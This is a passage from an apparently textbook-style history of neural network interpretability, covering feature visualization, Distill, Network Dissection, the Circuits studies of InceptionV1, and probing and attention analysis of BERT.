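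The estimate fails where the slope is flat, as Simonyan's maps did, and some researchers have borrowed the same fix, averaging gradients along a path. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, explain one output at a time, as saliency maps do. They trace that output through features inside the model rather than attributing it only to the input, and their readers are mostly researchers.

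## Feature visualization and the journal Distill

A saliency map explains one answer about one image. Some researchers instead wanted to know what a network had learned in general, so they studied its neurons. If a neuron becomes active whenever a photograph contains a wheel, it is a wheel detector, whatever the network answers about any particular photograph. On this view, understanding a network means knowing what its neurons respond to. Developers can use that knowledge to check whether the network learned what they intended.

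The simplest way to find out is to collect the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. But ten pictures of bicycles may share wheels, roads and riders, and the collection alone doesn't show which of these the neuron needs. Feature visualization gets around this by making an image from scratch. (In convolutional networks, researchers usually count a filter as one neuron, because it computes the same thing at every position.)

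### Climbing a neuron's gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for

x* = the image x that maximizes h(x), among all images with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron, and ‖x‖ is the size of the pixel values (the square root of the sum of their squares). Unlike training, feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The computer starts from random pixels and computes how fast the activation changes with each pixel. Then it adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to size ρ, and repeats until the activation stops rising.

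For the edge filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, the gradient is (−1, 0, 1) for every input. Each step therefore darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one, which produces a picture of a vertical edge. Without the limit on size, the activation would keep growing.

A neuron in a later layer depends on the pixels in a more complicated way, so different starting points could lead to different images. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points for each neuron in networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. Most led to roughly the same image, which suggested that a single image could describe a neuron.

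### DeepDream

Larger networks were harder to visualize. In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and tried to produce an image of a banana. This worked badly until they required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. When they generated dumbbells, the pictures also included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without one. Measuring accuracy on similar photographs would not have revealed that the network associated dumbbells with arms.

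The post became famous for a variation on the method that starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a layer detects in it. The computer maximizes the sum of the squared activations in the layer. Since the slope of a² is 2a, the most active neurons get the strongest push. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the next image looks more like a bird, which activates the bird neurons further. The network had trained mostly on pictures of animals, so animals appeared throughout the images. Alexander Mordvintsev told Artnome (2018) that the work began as an attempt to make a network add detail to real images, and that the network added details nobody expected. The technique, soon known as DeepDream, spread quickly among artists after Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code. It was of limited use for studying a network because each picture mixes the responses of a whole layer.

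### Getting rid of the noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported in *Feature Visualization* that when an image is optimized to activate a neuron without constraints, it fills with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples and arise partly because many networks skip positions or pool neighboring values between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

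One remedy is to blur the image at every step, though this also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step. Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions then stop activating the neuron, while an object such as a wheel is still recognizable after moving a few pixels. The strongest constraint is to search only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can produce. The results can look almost like photographs, but it may be unclear whether a detail came from the neuron or from the second network.

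Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%. They also described the image as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, and scaled the waves so that fine detail did not dominate. This improved the pictures a great deal, but they could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

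The researchers applied feature visualization to every neuron of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Early layers responded to edges, and later ones to textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. But a single picture often didn't show everything a neuron responded to. The picture for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures at once and optimized them to differ, some had no eyes, and fur was the only feature they all shared. Photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to the fur.

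One neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's last layers looked so incoherent because of faults in its design, made worse by weak visualization tools.

### Activation atlases

Pictures of neurons also left out how the neurons affect the network's answer, as Google's post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged in 2018. The Distill article of the same name combined the pictures with attribution to show, for example, that a floppy-ear detector supported the answer "Labrador retriever".

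Neurons act together, however, and there are far too many combinations to draw. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, drew only combinations that occur. They ran a million images through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each. An algorithm placed similar activations near each other on a flat map, which the researchers divided into cells. For each cell, they averaged the activations, made a picture that would produce that average, and labeled the cell with the class it most supported.

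An atlas comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained a cell that seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's label changed to "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The network gave the intended wrong label for about two in five images, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch.

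Computer-optimized patches work far more reliably, and many comparisons between classes revealed no such weakness. Still, a person had predicted a specific error by examining the network's internals, which is stronger evidence than a plausible picture. The atlases were less useful for improving models because atlases of two slightly different networks were too hard to compare.

### Network Dissection

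A person still had to look at each picture and decide what it showed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated that step. They assembled images in which people had labeled 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. They counted a neuron as active at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest. For each neuron and concept, they then computed

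IoU = (pixels in both the active region and the concept) / (pixels in either)

If a neuron is active on 200 pixels and lamps cover 150, with 50 in common, the score is 50/300, or about 0.17. The neuron's label is its highest-scoring concept, if that score exceeds 0.04.

That is a low threshold, since an active region and a concept of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. But high scores are often impossible, because a neuron active on 0.5% of positions cannot score above 0.05 for a concept that covers a tenth of them. A neuron with a modest score can also be a useful detector. Bau, Zhu and colleagues later described one in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). It scored 0.09 for airplanes, yet its activation alone separated airplanes from other objects in new images with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

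The 2017 paper mainly counted distinct concepts rather than labeled neurons. In the 2020 study, the 512 neurons of one layer matched 93 concepts, including 51 kinds of object. Each neuron got at most one label, so at least 18% of them had one. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in the network with the best results, only a small fraction of neurons had a label and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any neuron.

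People could describe more neurons than the automatic method could. Raters agreed with descriptions written by other people for 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier. For those 194 neurons, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. An earlier study from the same group, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), used only human labels, and about 60% of neurons in each layer met its standard.

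Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons were easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. They replaced a layer's 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them, a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. The network's abilities did not change, but the number of distinct concepts matched by its units fell by 80%. Interpretability was therefore a property of the individual neurons and did not follow from accuracy.

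In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used the labels to follow neurons through training. When they retrained an object classifier on scenes, 139 of 256 neurons still responded to the same concepts. One neuron switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls, and two other dog detectors came to respond to horses and cows.

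A neuron's match with a concept does not prove that the network uses the neuron for that concept. The 2020 study tested this by switching neurons off and on. The four most important neurons for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. In a network that generates images, switching off 20 tree neurons removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Switching on door neurons added doors to buildings but not to the sky. These results largely resolve the objection for the neurons tested, but most neurons were not tested this way.

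### Sentiment and Spider-Man

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data had no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 neurons tracked whether the text was positive or negative. That neuron alone classified film reviews with about 92% accuracy, less than a point below a classifier that used all 4,096. Fixing the neuron's value while the network generated reviews made them positive or negative, depending on the value. Other concepts might not get a neuron of their own, because the researchers had chosen training text similar to their test, and reviews consist largely of praise and complaint.

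In 2021 Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. The researchers compared such multimodal neurons to cells in the human brain that respond to both a celebrity's face and written name. This overlap between words and things also suggested a weakness, since CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. Cammarata credits this paper with the idea that a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses often develop from one another. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

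Feature visualization transferred less easily to language models, partly because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. Large models also have millions of neurons, and Davies and Khakzar note that there is no accepted way to choose which ones to study. Later experiments on image models tested whether feature visualizations help people more than ordinary photographs do, and whether someone can alter a network so that it produces misleading visualizations.

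### Distill

Much of this work appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal. According to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and the startup investor Y Combinator founded Distill in March 2017. Its editors included Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who wrote the feature visualization and atlas articles with colleagues.

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) argued that researchers leave too much work to their readers. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to make an effort to understand it. If a post has 100,000 readers, saving each of them one second saves almost 28 hours. As a field grows, this effort becomes too much, so researchers specialize and lose touch with each other's work. Olah and Carter thought that many people wanted to write better explanations but had no career path for it, because institutions did not count explanations as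 research.

Distill's articles were web pages with interactive diagrams, which suited work based on thousands of pictures. Some linked to notebooks that reproduced a figure in the browser and let readers change the experiment. Distill (2018) reported that over 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3% of the readers of those articles. The journal's 12 papers had attracted more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations each.

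Each article had a public record of its revisions and reviews on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where readers could propose corrections. Editors helped authors with writing and diagrams, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and then had to decide whether to publish the result. Editors wrote many of the articles, so the journal often needed outsiders to handle those submissions. Ian Goodfellow, a member of its steering committee, oversaw the review of *Feature Visualization*, and David Bau was one of the reviewers of the atlas article.

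On July 2, 2021, the editors announced a one-year pause that they might extend indefinitely, and the journal has not resumed. All of them were volunteers, and several had burned out. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), they also gave up the theory behind the journal, which was that formal publication would earn interactive articles academic credit. They now believed that open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, and that publication in Distill had not persuaded conservative ones. They thought the main obstacle was the effort and rare mix of skills that such articles required. The editors had not measured any of this, but few people had more experience of the problem.

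Distill's editors recommended self-publication, and Anthropic's interpretability team, which Olah went on to lead, publishes long interactive articles on its own site. This avoids a journal's delays, but it also means that no independent editor can reject a paper. Distill's page template remains free to use, and *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, teaches feature visualization with the journal's figures. In its last two years, Distill also published the Circuits articles, which used pictures of neurons to study the connections between them.

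## Circuits in image models

Feature visualization shows what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes that response. In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to read the computation from the weights. Starting in March 2020, his team at OpenAI published its findings in the Circuits thread, a collection that Distill opened to outside contributors and critics. The thread concentrated on InceptionV1 because a group could conceivably study all of its roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps.

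On this view, understanding a network means reverse-engineering it, as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. The team treated this work mainly as a natural science. They wanted true statements about small parts of a network and hoped these would eventually combine into statements about the whole.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

In the opening essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims that they called speculative:

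1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, and often to a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

They took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

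The evidence for the first claim came from thousands of hours spent looking at neurons and a few detailed case studies. Some neurons detected curves, and one detected dogs' heads from any angle. Fifteen others responded to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. The team had not expected these "high-low frequency detectors", which help later layers detect the edges of objects.

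To support the second claim, the essay presented three circuits. One recognizes dogs' heads over four layers, with separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right that inhibit each other. A later neuron responds to heads facing either way. This orderly solution surprised the team, because the network could have simply responded to fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for the third claim anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks with different designs, but had not compared the networks systematically.

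### Testing the curve detectors

Most researchers agreed that image networks detect edges, but many doubted that single neurons detect anything as complex as an ear or a face. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and they are easy to draw, so the team used them as a test case. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to respond to curves facing a particular way. They ran several kinds of test:

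- They used feature visualization, which always produced curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety.
- Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the neurons. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned.
- They rotated photographs that activated one detector. As its activation fell, that of the detector for the next orientation rose.
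- They drew artificial curves, some of which activated a neuron far more than ordinary images did, by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Color and brightness made little difference.
- They drew angles and gradually rounded them off. The rounder the shape, the stronger the response.

In the photographs, the neuron that Cammarata studied was active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases contained no obvious curve. To weigh rare strong activations against common weak ones, the team multiplied each activation by how often it occurred, so that one activation of 500 counted as much as fifty activations of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

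The team attributed the rest to noise and labeling mistakes. When they visualized what had activated the neuron in images that supposedly had no curves, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. However, they built those visualizations from features in the previous layer, many of which detect lines and curves themselves, so some curves might have appeared anyway. The drawings also showed that the detectors were fragile, since a barely visible change in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

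### Reading the curve circuit

The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors that respond to short pieces of curve. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each simple detector to each full one, with one weight for each position where the simple detector might be active. When both prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve. For an arch, a simplified grid with round numbers would be

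```
0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 0
1 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

If an image contains the whole arch, the simple detector is active at all five marked positions. With an activation of 1 at each, the sum is 5. If the image contains only the top of the arch, the sum is 3, and the full detector responds more weakly.

The weights from a simple detector for the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve, here −1 at each marked position. Suppose the image contains a U-shaped curve that touches the top of the arch at three positions. The sum is −3, so the full detector's activation is zero. At every point along the full detector's curve, a small piece bending the right way therefore raises the sum, and one bending the wrong way lowers it.

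Rotating the grid of weights for one curve detector gives approximately the weights for a detector facing another direction, so a researcher who understands one detector largely understands the others. Weights in the next layer can be read the same way, since detectors for circles and spirals have positive weights from curve detectors arranged in those shapes.

Someone who understands the algorithm should be able to write it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, building lines from edges and curves from lines, without copying the trained values. Their artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as those in the trained network did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is the strongest evidence for the second claim, because a badly mistaken account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that behaved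 differently. But the artificial neurons handled colors and textures less well, and the trained network has many small weights whose role the team did not understand.

### Cats, cars and dogs

In a later layer, one neuron responds to car windows, another to car bodies and a third to wheels. All three have large weights to a car detector in the next layer. The window neuron's weights are positive near the top of the grid, and the wheel neuron's are positive near the bottom. The car detector therefore responds to windows above wheels, which is how cars usually appear in photographs.

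In the next layer, the car detector's output went to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, though the team had expected to find another car detector there.

The cat-and-car neuron from *Feature Visualization*, in a still later layer, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether it detected something that cats and cars share, but its feature visualizations contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of anything in common. AISafety.info gives sleekness as an example of a shared property, and a neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets. Olah and colleagues called neurons like the cat-and-car neuron polysemantic and described them as a major challenge for the program. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections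 between meanings, so researchers cannot read it as they read the weights between curve detectors.

The car circuit suggested an explanation. The network already had a clean car detector and then mixed its output into other neurons, so trouble telling cars from dogs did not seem to be the cause. Olah and colleagues proposed that the mixing saved neurons, and they called it superposition. A layer with n neurons can hold only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can determine which was present. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now thinks they misread it and says he never saw a second one.

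The first claim allowed for features that are combinations of neurons, and a later study found curve detectors of this kind. *Curve Detectors* had noted gaps in the orientations covered by the ten neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a second network to break the layer's activations down into learned directions. Some of these directions were additional curve detectors that filled gaps. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

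### Welcome and criticism

The approach was new in computer vision and attracted interest from several fields. The thread's public chat channel grew from more than 300 people to more than 600 by January 2021. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) welcomed "specific, concrete, testable claims" that a field might build on. Neuroscientists recognized many of the methods from their own field and gave advice. In 2019, for example, Brian Wandell pressed the team about the lack of tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as a stimulus changes, and stressed the importance of studying neurons in families. Some vision scientists later looked for circuits themselves. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, reports that keeping a median of 5% of a network's connections preserved most of an output neuron's ability to recognize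 its category.

The sharpest criticism came in October 2020 in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos of Facebook AI Research. They listed *Zoom In* among many works that explain networks through single neurons, often with only pictures as evidence. They warned that researchers who inspect pictures can unintentionally choose flattering examples or see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. They also objected that many claims were too weak. The claim that a network contains curve detectors is falsifiable, but finding one does not show that the network needs it.

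Leavitt and Morcos found evidence that neurons that look easy to interpret can be unimportant. They trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond to some classes much more than others. The networks performed about as well without such neurons, and sometimes better. This result is weaker evidence against the importance of curve detectors, which respond to round objects of many classes.

They also described a better experiment, using curves as their example. If single curve neurons matter, switching them off should reduce accuracy on round objects, with the largest drops coming from the most selective neurons. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction that spans many neurons should reduce accuracy more. The curve studies established a great deal about what ten neurons respond to and how the network builds them, but focused much less on how far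 the network's final answers depend on those neurons.

*Zoom In* had anticipated part of this criticism seven months earlier. Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They accepted that much of their work was qualitative, but pointed out that the discovery of cells was too. By their account, scientists made little use of the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through it. The comparison is a fair defense of exploratory work, but it gives no way to tell which qualitative findings will hold up. The hand-written neurons are a better answer to the charge that claims about circuits can't be falsified. In 2026 Lee and colleagues judged that mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than other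 interpretability research, but that most of its hypotheses are still only weakly or moderately falsifiable.

The work was also slow. The team expected to understand the ten curve neurons in a week but spent months on them. They argued that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance, and they sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, though many got only a few minutes of attention. Readers could click on any of these neurons to see its strongest connections, which partly guarded against hand-picked examples.

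### Automatic searches

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to automate the search for circuits. They ran InceptionV1 on 100 photographs of cars and scored every pair of neurons in neighboring layers. Each score was the first neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the second neuron's activation with respect to the first's. The search found all four neurons of the original car circuit and other car-related neurons that the OpenAI team had not included.

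A second experiment was less favorable to reading weights. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on composite images, such as a tabby cat beside a pair of pajamas, and tried to remove the network's ability to recognize one of the two. Cutting the circuits that their method found greatly reduced accuracy on the affected classes. Cutting circuits chosen at random or for their large weights had almost no effect. A large weight contributes nothing if the neuron behind it is inactive on the images being tested. Choosing circuits by weight is cruder than the OpenAI team's method, which also examined what each neuron responded to, but the result shows that weights alone are a poor guide to which connections matter.

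The same search found neurons in CLIP that respond to written words and caused its iPod mistake. Switching off a text circuit raised accuracy from 3% to 87% on pictures of traffic lights with misleading text.

### Do the same features recur?

If the third claim is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every new model. If it is false, they have to start again with each network, and Olah and colleagues thought researchers would then have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society. Earlier studies had found that neurons in different networks are often highly correlated, but correlation does not show that the neurons detect the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would also be correlated.

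*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) provided better evidence by comparing circuits as well as responses. In InceptionV1, the detectors receive input from two groups of neurons, one for fine detail and one for smooth areas, with positive weights on opposite sides. The researchers found similar detectors in three other networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. When they analyzed the weights in several of these networks, they found the same two components in the same arrangement. This supports the claim for one family of features in early layers. However, the researchers belonged to the team that had proposed the claim, and they did not test complex features such as the car detector.

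Olah and colleagues had suggested a harder test: predict a feature from artificial networks, then find it in an animal. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. In February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict the responses. They used this network to generate varied images that should strongly activate each neuron, then showed the images to the same mice. The images produced about 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, compared with the 85% the network had predicted.

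Many of the mouse neurons responded to a fine texture in one part of their field of view and a coarser pattern in the other. The boundary between the two parts tended to line up with the edges of objects. These neurons closely resemble the artificial detectors in InceptionV1, but their coarse part had to be one particular pattern in a fixed position, while the artificial detectors respond to smooth areas in general.

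## Probing, attention analysis and causal interventions in language models

Researchers studying language models had an advantage over those studying images. Linguists had already labeled large collections of text for parts of speech, grammatical structure and which words refer to the same person or thing. A researcher could guess that a model represents, say, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and then test the guess. The Circuits team had mostly worked in the opposite order, looking at neurons and then deciding what they detected.

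Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to about 2016. Most of these studies examined recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a vector, called the state, from each word to the next. A workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks.

### Parts of speech in BERT

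A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's activations. To find out whether a network represents parts of speech, a researcher

1. collects sentences in which people have labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on;
2. runs the network on them with its weights fixed, and records each word's vector at some layer;
3. trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the vectors;
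4. measures the classifier's accuracy on new sentences;
5. compares that accuracy with what a similar classifier achieves on cruder information.

The comparison matters because many words are nearly always the same part of speech. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found that probes got 89% of part-of-speech labels right using only the vectors from before BERT's first layer, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence. BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, learned from 3.3 billion words of English, mainly by filling in missing words, so its attention heads can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

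Older language software worked in stages. It labeled parts of speech, then parsed the grammar, then determined who did what to whom, and finally worked out which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues tested whether the same order appears in BERT's layers. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and computed

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

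where Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10 = 1.5. They also let a single probe learn how much weight to give each layer. By both measures, the stages came in roughly the traditional order. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

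Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes for early layers labeled Toronto as a place. Once the probes identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", they relabeled it as an organization, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues described this as BERT revising its decision, but the labels came from the probes, and BERT may never have made such a decision. They did warn that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

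### Syntax trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the keys to the cabinet fell", "keys" is linked to "fell", "to" to "keys", and "cabinet" to "to". Although "cabinet" is next to "fell" in the sentence, it is three links away in the tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network's vectors encode all of these distances together. Their probe is a matrix B that gives the squared distance between words i and j as

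d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ is the network's vector for word i. Training adjusts B to minimize the average gap between d(i, j)² and the number of links separating the two words. The same B has to work for every sentence.

Suppose B places "keys" at (0, 0, 0), "fell" at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (0, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (0, 1, 1). The squared distance from "fell" to "cabinet" is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, as in the tree, and the other five pairs match too. Squared distances can represent any tree because each link can have its own perpendicular direction. A program recovers a tree from the distances by joining all the words using the shortest possible links.

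At its best layer, the larger version of BERT gave trees with 82.5% of the links correct, compared with 48.9% from linking each word to the next one. The strongest baseline scored 59.8%. It passed ordinary word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, which added some context to each vector without having learned anything about grammar. Most of BERT's advantage therefore seems to come from what it had learned. The probe also needed only 64 to 128 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions, so the grammatical information took up a small part of the space.

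Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network would have made a more accurate probe. But a deep network might learn to parse sentences itself, in which case its success would reveal little about BERT. Hewitt and Percy Liang then addressed this problem with control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn on its own. The structural probe is still in use. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applied it together with an extension that also recovers the type and direction of each link, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fitted one at each stage of the residual stream.

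### What BERT's heads attend to

Attention seemed to offer a more direct view, since a transformer computes how much weight each word gives to every other word, and a researcher can simply read the numbers. For each word i, an attention head computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The weight from word i to word j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

and the head's output for word i is the sum of the value vectors in these proportions. If three words have scores qᵢ · kⱼ of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

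In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested the 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT against labeled grammar. They treated the word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, so they didn't need to train a probe. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Another matched words such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed position. A third linked expressions to an earlier mention of the same thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based program. But no single head captured grammar as a whole, and the best one found 34.5% of all links, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

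In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to a marker that BERT's input format places at the end of each piece of text. The head for direct objects attended mostly to this marker when the current word was not a noun. Clark and colleagues computed gradients and found that changing the attention to the marker barely affected BERT's output. They suggested that heads attend to the marker when their function does not apply. If so, a large attention weight does not always mean that the word mattered.

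### Is attention an explanation?

Many papers had used attention weights to explain a model's answers. Given a negative film review, for instance, a program could highlight "waste" because that word had the largest weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on recurrent networks with one layer of attention. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them greatly should change the prediction.

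On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.37 in a recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the difference arose because a recurrent network's vector for a word such as "waste" also contains information about the words around it. Highlighting the word can then be misleading even if the network relied on that vector.

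For the other test, they kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often succeeded. In one review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the network's score for a positive review stayed at 0.01. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and changing the attention did change the prediction.

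Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, after disconnecting them from the part of the network that normally computes them. It was unsurprising that a search found other weights that worked, since an average film review has 179 words and the search had to preserve only one output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all words. This hardly affected accuracy on two news datasets, so those datasets could not settle whether attention explains a model's predictions.

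They then trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This also worked, though the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that sees every word in isolation, to test whether the weights picked out informative words. The table shows F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

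| Weights given to the simple classifier | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original network's attention | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original attention weights had therefore captured some information about which words matter that the alternative weights mostly lacked. On a fourth dataset, about anemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals, but they also differed less from the originals there.

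Despite their opposing titles, both papers found that a network can make nearly the same predictions with different attention, so an attention map is not the only possible account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that it can still be a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Their experiments support the intermediate claim that attention weights contain real information about the words' importance. How easily researchers can manipulate attention also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce alternative attention patterns on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

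*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers generally considered raw attention weights unfaithful. One reason is that the weights don't reflect the length of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4. Newer methods take both the weight and the vector's length into account.

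### Information that a model does not use

Probes have a similar weakness, because they can detect information that the model does not use. In the network that predicted arrests, neuron B is active only for people under 25 with no prior arrests. If the output neuron's weight on B were 0 instead of 0.4, a probe could still read this fact from B, but B would have no effect on the prediction. To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the output changes.

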